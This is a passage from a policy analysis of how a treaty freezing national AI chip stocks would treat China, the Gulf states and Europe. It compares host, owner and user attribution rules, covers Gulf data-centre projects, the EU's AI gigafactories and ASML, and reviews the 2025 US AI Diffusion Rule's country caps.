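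The forecast that China will have 15% of the world's gigawatts in 2031 is only weak evidence to the contrary. If Chinese owners' chips still needed 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's, 15% of the power would run slightly less than 7% of the compute, compared with 5% today. If they needed five times as much, it would run only 3.4%. A freeze could therefore leave China with a smaller share of gigawatts than it would otherwise have, but a larger share of H100e.

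### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese officials have talked about equal access and monopoly more than about limits on computing power. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength. It opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and cited a shortage of chips as an obstacle.

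At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in calling for red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. They also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. These thresholds apply to each training run, regardless of how many chips a country owns.

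None of these statements mentions grandfathering or existing chip stocks. The language on equal rights could equally support a demand for a larger allowance or a refusal to accept any limit while China is behind.

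## The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia plan data centres with a combined capacity of more than 11 GW, over a third of the world's total at the start of 2026. Very little of it is running. A freeze on existing stocks would rule out most of the rest, unless the treaty counted chips on order or sites under construction.

### What is running and what is planned

The main Emirati project is a 5 GW campus with a first phase of 1 GW. The U.S. and Emirati governments announced it during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company that the Emirati national security adviser controls, leads the project with American partners. It is building the 1 GW phase, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says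 UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

The first 200 MW are due in 2026. In late October, G42 still expected them that year but had given no date, and on 17 November IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described them as still to come. Accounts differ on the size of this first part. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* puts it at 250 MW and notes that officials have also mentioned 300 and 500 MW.

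Saudi Arabia's plans centre on Humain, a company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and xAI among Humain's partners. Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity and says it is on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) carries an August announcement that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were already running in the kingdom and serving Humain's customers.

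Humain's next steps are far smaller than 6 GW. In October, it announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, with the first installations planned for late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will take 50 MW of that. The neocloud Nebius is the first customer for a very large campus Humain plans at Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

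| | UAE campus, including Stargate UAE | Humain's Saudi projects |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or lead developer | G42 | Humain |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, for Stargate UAE | Humain |
| Intended users | OpenAI and its customers, including Emirati agencies and companies | Humain's customers, an American company, Nebius |
| Chips the United States has approved | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 (November 2025); no licence needed for listed recipients since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents (November 2025) |
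| Chips delivered | A first batch (May 2026) | AMD systems (by August 2026) |
| Power switched on | None confirmed by mid-November 2026; 200 MW due by the end of the year | AMD systems running (August 2026) |
| Announced total | 5 GW | More than 6 GW |

### Approvals and deliveries

The United States approved chip exports to the Emirates for American companies before it approved them for G42. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country and had received licences in September for the equivalent of another 60,400. At 0.31 H100e per A100, that is about 6,700 H100e in place and another 19,000 licensed.

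In October 2025, Oracle and other American customers received licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). None of the licences were for G42, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* notes. G42 and Humain got approvals a month later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 87,500 H100e if a GB300 is rated at about 2.5 H100e. That figure would double if the department meant the two-chip board that Nvidia also calls a GB300.

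The May 2025 agreement reportedly allows the Emirates to buy up to 500,000 American chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. If all were GB300s, one year's quota would come to 1.25 million H100e, more than Chinese customers officially owned at the end of 2025. But the first chips did not arrive until a year after the agreement was announced, according to Startup Scene's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026). Middle East AI News also reports the shipment, without saying how many chips it contained.

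### The Emirati allowance under three attribution rules

Suppose that by the baseline date Microsoft and G42 have received every chip named in their 2025 approvals, and the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE are running. Stargate Abilene in Texas fits about 250,000 H100e into slightly more than 200 MW, so the first 200 MW in the UAE should hold about the same.

| Chips | H100e | Host | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
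| Microsoft | 26,000 | UAE | United States | United States |
| G42 | 87,500 | UAE | UAE | UAE |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 250,000 | UAE | United States | United States |
| **UAE allowance** | | **363,500** | **87,500** | **87,500** |

The host rule gives the Emirates about four times as much as either of the others. If G42 installs its own chips at Stargate UAE, the table includes them twice, and correcting for this lowers the host total to 276,000.

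The owner column is based on the assumption that Oracle buys the chips for Stargate UAE, as it reportedly does in Abilene. If G42 bought them instead and leased them to Oracle, the Emirati allowance under the owner rule would rise to 337,500. The user column is based on the assumption that G42 runs its chips for itself or for Emirati customers. But its chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes to export AI services, and the more of its chips G42 rents to foreign companies, the less the Emirates would get under the user rule. Emirati agencies will also use OpenAI's models on the Stargate chips, but the Emirates would get no allowance for that use if a treaty defined the user as the company running the model.

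For Humain, the user rule matters most. Saudi Arabia would host all 84 MW of the Nvidia expansion, and would also own it if Humain buys the chips. But 50 MW is going to an American customer, so Saudi Arabia would get credit for at most 34 MW, or 40%, under the user rule. The Neom campus is harder to assign because Nebius itself rents out chips, so inspectors would need to know its customers as well as Humain's.

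### What American approval requires

Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 approvals and monitors compliance continuously. Microsoft describes similar conditions for its own licences. Its agreement with G42 covers physical security, cybersecurity, technology transfer and checks on customers' identities. In exchange for access, the Emirates also agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

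In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, relaxed the rules for the Emirates. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that advanced AI chips no longer need a licence if the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and several American companies, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. Others can ask the bureau to add them. Restrictions on particular end uses and end users still apply. The change covers only the Emirates, so Saudi Arabia's Humain still depends on licences.

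G42 and Core42 will lose their place on the list in April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies". Egan and colleagues give the deadline as 10 April, while Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* gives 6 April. Under the owner rule, the Emirates could lose their whole allowance because of this condition. If G42 became an American company, its 87,500 H100e would count toward the United States, unless the treaty assigned chips by who controls a company rather than where it is legally based. If G42 stayed Emirati, the chips would count toward the Emirates, but it would need licences to buy more. The Emirates could avoid this choice by having government agencies own the chips, since the agencies' approval has no such condition.

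An allowance based on these chips would protect the Emirates from other treaty parties but not from the United States, which could stop new deliveries. Data centres replace their chips every three to six years, according to an estimate that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite. Without replacements, the Emirates would still have their allowance but eventually no modern chips to use under it. Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier, but it makes too few chips to meet demand in China, and the Emirates have promised to cut AI ties with China.

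American policy towards the Gulf has also changed quickly. In January 2025, Washington planned to impose a national chip quota on the Emirates. Eighteen months later, it exempted the country's leading AI company from licensing. A later administration could reverse the exemption just as quickly.

A treaty could make the allowance more secure by requiring parties that export chips to permit replacements up to each country's limit. The United States would then give up much of its leverage over how Gulf companies use its chips. It would probably insist on an exception for buyers who break their security conditions, and the parties would have to decide whether Washington alone could declare a breach.

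### Credit for orders and construction

For the Emirates, the choice between counting installed chips and counting planned ones matters even more than the attribution rule. Each row below adds another category to the row above, under the host rule:

| What the treaty credits | UAE allowance (H100e) | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in the country in November 2025 | 6,700 | 0.01 GW |
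| Chips that the 2025 approvals allow Microsoft and G42 to buy | 113,000 | 0.1 GW |
| The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 363,000 | 0.3 GW |
| The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE | 1.4 million | 1.1 GW |
| The other 4 GW of the campus | 6.4 million | 5.1 GW |

The first figure is too low for the whole country, because other companies must have had chips there too. The last two are conservative, because they assume the same compute per megawatt as in Abilene, and later chips will be more efficient. Even so, crediting the Emirates with the full campus would give them almost a third as much compute as vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

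The baseline date has a similar effect even if only installed chips count. At the end of 2025, Microsoft's 6,700 H100e were 0.03% of the world's 20 million. If the first 200 MW open on time and all the chips in the 2025 approvals arrive, the Emirates will host about 363,000 H100e at the end of 2026. By then the world should have 40–60 million, so the Emirates' share would be 0.6–0.9%. If the 200 MW open in January 2027, an end-of-2026 baseline would exclude them, and the country's allowance would fall by more than two-thirds.

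A cliff like that is a good argument for crediting some unfinished projects, but Humain's latest financing shows how easily such credit could become excessive. In November 2026, Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with a Saudi state fund, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one loan, of up to $293 million, is for chips that use about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations and transmission lines that could serve 1 GW.

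At Abilene's ratio, 25 MW would support about 31,000 H100e, and 1 GW would support 1.25 million. If a treaty gave credit for grid connections, Saudi Arabia could claim an allowance 40 times as large as the chip loan would support. It would borrow about $300 per H100e of allowance through the grid loan and about $9,400 through the chip loan.

Contracts are better evidence, but some are more binding than others. The two loans convert just over half of a non-binding framework that Humain and the fund signed in January. A treaty could credit only chips that a buyer had paid for before the baseline date and then installed within, say, 12 months. This rule would cover a site like the first part of Stargate UAE if it opened a few weeks late. It would exclude most of the 5 GW and nearly all of Humain's 6 GW.

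### Building times and the war with Iran

The Emirates would gain from a later baseline partly because they build fast. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a large data centre there typically takes about 22 months from project approval to running chips, the shortest time among the ten countries in their model. The United States is second at 24 months, and Germany is last at 42.

The difference between the first two is small and uncertain. The estimates cover both completed and announced projects, so they may include some optimistic schedules, and they leave out planning before approval. Individual sites vary by much more than this difference, and OpenAI's first 147 MW in Abilene took only 13 months. Still, a two-month lead might be worth about $120 million, since in the model a three-month delay costs a 100 MW American site about $178 million over its lifetime.

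Even 22 months is a long time given how fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing. At that pace, a project approved in May 2025, when the campus was announced, would typically start running in March 2027. The first 200 MW would therefore have to be completed faster than the Emirates' average to count at the end of 2026.

These estimates also leave out the war, which began in February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reports. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

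Emirati officials are now revising their plans for the campus. G42 says the work is progressing as planned, but people familiar with the project told Reuters that only the first phase would probably stay on the original site. The remaining capacity would be spread across the country, some of it underground, with air defences. Treaty credit for a "site under construction" would be hard to apply if most of the capacity moved elsewhere. Scattered, fortified buildings would also be harder to inspect than a single campus, particularly as officials are considering putting military data inside mountains.

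The price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, according to an estimate that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite. Builders also faced disruption at the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah. The model includes two scenarios for the effect on Emirati projects:

| Scenario | Delay | Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, share of capital cost | UAE returns compared with the United States |
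|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower, sixth of ten countries |

In another run of the model, an 18-month delay drops the Emirates only to fourth place. Insurance and construction costs must therefore account for much of the country's fall in the long-war scenario. Both scenarios could understate the cost of insurance. The quoted price is 5% of the amount insured, five times the rate in the worse scenario, though an owner might insure only part of a site and prices may since have fallen.

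A treaty would also need a rule for chips destroyed in an attack. If the baseline counted only installed chips, a missile strike the day before the count would permanently lower the host's allowance, while a strike the day after would not, provided the treaty allowed replacements. The parties could avoid this by counting every chip that ran at any time in the previous year.

### Holders or latecomers

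Judged by their current stocks, both countries are latecomers whose buildup a baseline would stop. It is less certain that a freeze would also deny the Emirates a larger share of world compute, because that depends on how much of the campus gets built. If the world total grows 2.2-fold in 2026, as Europe 2031 forecasts, it will reach about 66 GW, and the campus's first 200 MW would be 0.3% of it. The forecast total for 2031 is 373 GW, of which the full 5 GW campus would be 1.3%. A freeze at the end of 2026 would therefore leave the campus's share about three-quarters lower than it would otherwise be. But if only the 1 GW of Stargate UAE were running by 2031, the campus's share would still be about 0.3%, and the freeze would not reduce it.

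Saudi Arabia has more to lose relative to its current position. Even if all 84 MW of the Nvidia expansion were running at the end of 2026, they would make up only 0.13% of the world total. Humain's full 6 GW would make up 1.6% in 2031, but Humain has secured loans for only a small part of that capacity, so the forecast loss is much less certain than the small starting share.

Under the owner rule, a baseline would protect mostly American companies in the Gulf. Gulf governments would therefore want the host rule, a late baseline date and some credit for construction.

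The Gulf states would have some bargaining power, because a treaty that limited chips by host country would work poorly without them. If the Emirates and Saudi Arabia stayed out, American companies that had reached the limit at home could build there instead, using Gulf money and electricity. The United States could block chip exports to the Gulf, but the other parties would have to trust it to act against the interests of its own companies. Those parties might prefer to offer the Gulf states a larger allowance in return for joining.

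## Europe

Europe, unlike the Gulf states, already hosts a measurable share of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 puts the whole continent at roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% analysts reported for early 2025. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the European Union alone at less than 5%. Five percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be 1 million, about as much as Chinese customers officially own.

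Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also write that, as of June 2026, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appeared to have less computing power than the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. That campus had about 470,000 H100e in December 2025, or 2.4% of the chips sold worldwide. Unless the campus grew a lot by June, either more than half of Europe's compute is outside the reported sites or the 5% estimate is too high.

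### A forecast built from a list of sites

For its forecast, Europe 2031 compiled a database of known and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 MW, using company press releases, trade publications, national and local newspapers, and existing datasets such as Epoch AI's. The sites total about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. Their opening dates produce the temporary rise to 8% of world compute in 2028.

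On these figures, the share seems likely to dip before it rises. Europe's 2 GW would be only 3% of the roughly 66 GW forecast for the world at the end of 2026, so a baseline set then could give Europe a much smaller share than the 5% usually quoted. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the database leaves out general-purpose data centres that also hold some AI chips.

The fall after 2028 may partly come from the method. A list compiled in 2026 gets less complete towards the end, because developers have probably not yet announced many of the sites that will open in 2030 or 2031. But the forecasters also assume that companies will build most of what they have announced, which could make the forecast too high. They think the two errors partly cancel out.

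AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) finds that the ten largest of the 101 projects in the database account for more than half of the planned capacity. It also warns of possible double counting, since a planned Dutch site could become one of the EU's own AI gigafactories. AI World's total for Europe is about a third of Europe 2031's, although the two give France similar shares. AI World puts France at 2.4 GW, or 35% of the continent, which implies less than 7 GW for all of Europe. Europe 2031 gives France 37% of almost 21 GW, or nearly 8 GW.

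### The EU, Norway and the United Kingdom

The EU, Norway and the United Kingdom would probably join a treaty as separate parties, and the data on each are uneven:

| | Today | Forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Less than 5% of world compute | About 17 GW, including France (37% of Europe's total) and Germany (9%) |
| Norway | One of Europe's leading hosts | 1.9 GW (9% of Europe's total) |
| United Kingdom | No separate AI estimate | At most 1.9 GW, including at least one site above 500 MW |

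Europe 2031 ranks France, Norway and Germany as the top three, which sets the ceiling for Britain. The EU figure is the European total minus Norway's figure and the British ceiling, without subtracting small non-EU hosts such as Switzerland and Iceland.

Figures for data centres of all kinds don't fill the gap. According to S&P Global, data centres drew 4.26 GW in Germany in 2025, 3.69 GW in the United Kingdom and 1.72 GW in France. France has by far the largest AI plans of the three, despite having the smallest load.

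Most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries. A freeze at existing stocks would preserve this distribution just as it is about to change. Norway would keep a relatively large allowance of its own, while France would lose most of its planned growth and would have to bargain with other EU members over a shared total.

### Who owns Europe's chips

No published count divides Europe's AI chips by owner, but American companies probably own most of them. Analysys Mason's *Hyperscalers are building and leasing high-power data centre campuses* (2026) finds that hyperscalers own only a fraction of Europe's operational data centres, although they run many large campuses. But they also rent space in other companies' buildings, and a tenant of that kind usually installs its own servers. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* describes the American companies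 as the biggest customers for such space. Cloud services offer a rough proxy for the result. The three largest American providers hold 70% of the European market, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade in Poland Insight's *Why Is Europe Losing the AI Race?*

European companies own much less. Deloitte cites a study in which companies from outside the United States and China manage 10% of the world's AI compute. That would be 2 million H100e, divided among companies from Europe, the Gulf, Japan, India and everywhere else. Epoch AI doesn't list any European owner separately.

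The public sector's holdings are smaller still. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, has deployed 12 machines. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100e, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). Even if all 12 were that large, they would hold 288,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the world total.

Suppose Europe hosts 1 million H100e and American companies own 70% of them, in line with their share of the cloud market. The host rule would give Europe 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total. The owner rule would give it about 300,000, or 1.5%, plus whatever European companies own abroad.

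The result under the user rule is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much capacity European companies rent abroad and how much of Europe's capacity serves American companies. Google DeepMind alone could change the British result completely. It has its headquarters in London and used an estimated 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than all of Europe hosts. The United Kingdom could claim all of it if the treaty assigned users by the location of the lab's headquarters, but none if it assigned them by parent company, as the United States would insist.

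### The gigafactories

The EU's main attempt to raise its share is a programme for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing sites that industry would build and the public sector would support. EuroHPC opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026. The terms, with the participating countries that Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists, are:

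| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum in the first phase, each | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum at full size, each | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money in the first phase, each | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in the second phase, each | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
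| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

All sites must be in the EU, so neither Norway nor the United Kingdom can host one. The seven together would start with at least 220,000 H100e, less than Stargate Abilene had at the end of 2025. At full size they would have at least 600,000, which is 3% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 but only 1–1.5% of the likely total a year later.

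The EU will buy computing time for five years after a site opens, but will not pay for construction. It will spend up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must contribute at least as much as the EU. EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion, so the builders have to raise most of the money and wait for public payments. Only €1 billion of EU money is firm. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that another €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget.

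The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, the month Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. By late October none had arrived, and the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November, it gave bidders for the medium sites until February so that governments could complete their budget procedures, as EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. It later extended the deadline for the large sites to 30 December.

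The EU has not yet chosen sites for its AI gigafactories. One known contender is a Spanish consortium that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission still plans to announce winners in early 2027 and start construction that year. Operators have up to 18 months from signing to open the first phase, so a site contracted in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028. A baseline in 2026 or 2027 would almost certainly exclude every gigafactory, unless the treaty gave credit for planned sites.

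Even a finished gigafactory might count only partly toward Europe. EU states or citizens must control the lead organisation in each consortium. The tender defines control broadly, covering voting rights, board appointments and financial ties as well as majority ownership, and a treaty could use a similar test for joint ventures. But American hyperscalers may rent capacity as major customers, and the services they run there can be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Open Future expects the companies with enough demand to make such sites profitable to include those whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. Under the user rule, the capacity American hyperscalers rent would count toward the United States.

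### What Europe would lose in a freeze

A freeze at 5% would leave Europe's share in 2031 only 0.6 percentage points below the default forecast, and it might leave Europe with a larger share than it would otherwise have. To hold 5% of the 373 GW forecast for 2031, Europe needs about 18.7 GW, or 89% of the capacity in the database. If more than about 11% of the database capacity never opens and nothing replaces it, Europe's share will fall below 5% without a freeze. The chips meant for that capacity would probably go elsewhere, because *Europe 2031* forecasts that manufacturers will sell nearly everything they can make.

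This result depends on Europe's starting share. If a baseline at the end of 2026 gave Europe only 3%, Europe would do better without a freeze as long as it built slightly more than half of the capacity in the database.

A freeze would also rule out the forecasters' more ambitious goal for Europe, which is to hold 15% of world compute by 2031 as a step towards matching its roughly 25% share of the world economy. Reaching 15% would take about 56 GW, 35 GW more than in the default forecast. Most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031, even if governments had committed to it in 2026.

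The value of that path depends on how likely Europe is to follow it. If Europe has a 10% chance of reaching a 15% share and otherwise ends up at 5.6%, its expected share is 6.5%, and a freeze at 5% would lower that by 1.5 percentage points. At even odds, the freeze would lower it by 5.3 points. The gigafactories' record so far supports the lower probability. All seven at full size would need at least 0.93 GW, less than 3% of the additional 35 GW. Private developers would have to build nearly all the rest, and many of them would be American.

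European governments may still refuse to give up the option of catching up, even if they are unlikely to use it. A government can tell voters that it is behind and trying to catch up, but would find it much harder to defend a treaty that forbids it from trying. Even in the default forecast, the absolute loss is also large, because the treaty would freeze Europe at about 1.5 GW instead of letting it grow to 21 GW.

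### ASML as bargaining power

Chip holdings understate Europe's importance to the industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which manufacturers need to make the most advanced AI chips. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. In theory, they could produce enough chips for 780–870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards, or more than 1 GW per machine. Under any of the three attribution rules, those chips count toward other countries unless they are held by Europeans or located in Europe.

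Europe could threaten to withhold ASML's lithography machines unless it received a larger allowance. The threat would be strongest before a freeze, while chipmakers are trying to expand. Afterwards they would only need to replace old chips. If chips last three to six years, maintaining a stock of 20 million H100e would take 3.3–6.7 million new ones a year. Existing machines could easily make that many, since vendors sold about 13 million in 2025. Europe would therefore have to settle its allowance before it signed. A freeze would also reduce ASML's sales, a loss that Europe's share of compute doesn't reflect.

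The threat would be difficult to use. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so the rest of the EU would need its consent. ASML also depends on American suppliers and makes the light source for its EUV machines in California. Washington could retaliate by restricting exports of the AI chips that the gigafactories depend on. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the programme, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). A ban on chip exports would hurt European builders within months, whereas chipmakers cut off from ASML could keep using the machines they already have. The threat would hardly affect China, which already cannot buy EUV machines.

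Europe also has some leverage because it hosts AI chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that a bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute could do real harm if it could credibly take that share offline, much as oil exporters can. But many of the chips in Europe presumably serve European customers, who would be among the first to lose service.

These assets probably won't win Europe the full 15%. If the total were frozen at 20 million H100e, Europe would need another 2 million, and taking them all from the United States would cut the American share from 72% to 62%. Europe could more realistically demand credit for the seven gigafactories at their full minimum size. If other parties gave up the 600,000 H100e needed for that credit, Europe would have 8% of the frozen total, the same share as in the default forecast for 2028.

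## The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The US government once drew up its own quotas on AI chips for most of the world, though no treaty has yet set national allowances. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips, including those made abroad with American technology, to any country, but exempted some buyers and capped how many chips others could get. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later, two days before companies had to comply, so BIS never enforced the quotas.

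### Three groups of countries

The rule's text, BIS (2025), names the favoured countries, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the embargoed ones:

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No cap and no individual licences for companies based in the group |
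| Middle | All other countries, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country, with exceptions |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

BIS applied the grouping to a buyer's parent company as well as to the location of the chips. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Germany would have needed an authorisation, while a German company doing the same would not.

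### The cap and the exceptions

Each middle-group country could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits it uses for each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,830, so the cap equals about 49,900 H100s. BIS could double the cap for a country whose government gave the United States security assurances.

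Multiplying by the number of digits avoids the undercount of chips without an 8-bit mode, but it also raises the score of chips that are especially fast with very short numbers. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that 13,166 of Nvidia's GB300s would fill the cap. Each GB300 therefore counts as 3.8 H100s under the cap, but is equivalent to only about 2.5 in 8-bit performance. A country that used its whole cap on GB300s would have had only about 33,000 H100e by the 8-bit measure.

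Small orders did not count toward the cap. Any company outside the embargoed countries could import the equivalent of 1,699 H100s a year without a licence, after certifying that it had not exceeded that amount. Thirty unrelated companies buying the maximum could import about 51,000 in one year, more than their country's three-year cap. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that one buyer could import as many through shell companies, and proposed lowering the threshold to about 300.

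Large buyers could apply for a national authorisation, which gave one company its own limit in one country. That limit rose from about 40,000 H100e in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. In return, the company had to meet American security standards, stop relying on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment, report its stock twice a year and give BIS a list of its customers.

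These chips did not count toward the country's cap either, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Three approved companies could have had 960,000 H100e in one country by 2027. The cap therefore limited buyers without authorisation, not the country's total.

### The limits on where operators could build

Companies based in the favoured group could apply for a universal authorisation, which covered data centres everywhere except the embargoed countries. BIS set three limits as shares of all the advanced AI chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. At least 75% of these chips had to be in the favoured group, and no more than 7% could be in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

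For an American operator with 1 million H100e, the limits work out as follows:

| Location | Limit (H100e) | One permitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 | 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 other favoured countries | At least 750,000 | 750,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 70,000 | 70,000 each in Malaysia, India and Brazil; 40,000 in the Emirates |

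The operator needs at least four middle-group countries to use its full allowance of 250,000 chips, because three countries at 70,000 each would take only 210,000. To put 100,000 chips in Malaysia, it has to own 1.43 million worldwide, which means adding 30,000 in Malaysia and about 400,000 elsewhere. At $25,000 per H100, the chips added elsewhere would cost about $10 billion.

### Who would have gained

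Because the 7% was a share of each operator's own total, the companies with the most chips could put the most in every country. With the holdings that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, the limits in one middle-group country would have been roughly:

| Buyer | Limit at the end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Google | 350,000 |
| Microsoft | 245,000 |
| Amazon | 175,000 |
| A local company with a national authorisation | 100,000 |
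| Oracle | 70,000 |
| All buyers without authorisation, together, through 2027 | 49,900, apart from small orders |

Patel and colleagues argued that BIS had designed the rule to favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign providers and over neoclouds from the middle group, and called the result regulatory capture. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the advantage with a Malaysian developer that had borrowed to build a data centre. The developer would have to start repaying the loan while four American departments considered its application. An American hyperscaler with a universal authorisation could install chips at once, so the developer would probably lease the building to it. Local customers would then build their software around that provider and find it expensive to leave.

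The charge of capture rests on these effects, because Patel and colleagues offer no evidence of who lobbied for what. Not all of the effects favoured the three companies. According to Patel and colleagues' data, Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would have taken it to the 7% limit. They also expected the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave and G42, to be mostly unaffected, because these could expand in favoured countries and get licences elsewhere.

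Oracle would have been the main American loser. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably exceed the limit. If Oracle had spent half of that on chips at $25,000 each, it would have had 130,000 H100e there and would have needed almost 1.9 million worldwide to stay within the limit. It owned just over 1 million at the end of 2025. BIS's guidance suggests that Oracle could have sought a national authorisation for Malaysia instead, but even that would have allowed only 100,000 H100e there by the end of 2025.

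CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most of any country. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW in 2027, much of it for Chinese tenants. Australia, which had about 3 GW planned and faced no cap, could have taken some of that business. Some Gulf and Central Asian buyers would have been better off under the rule, because they had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip.

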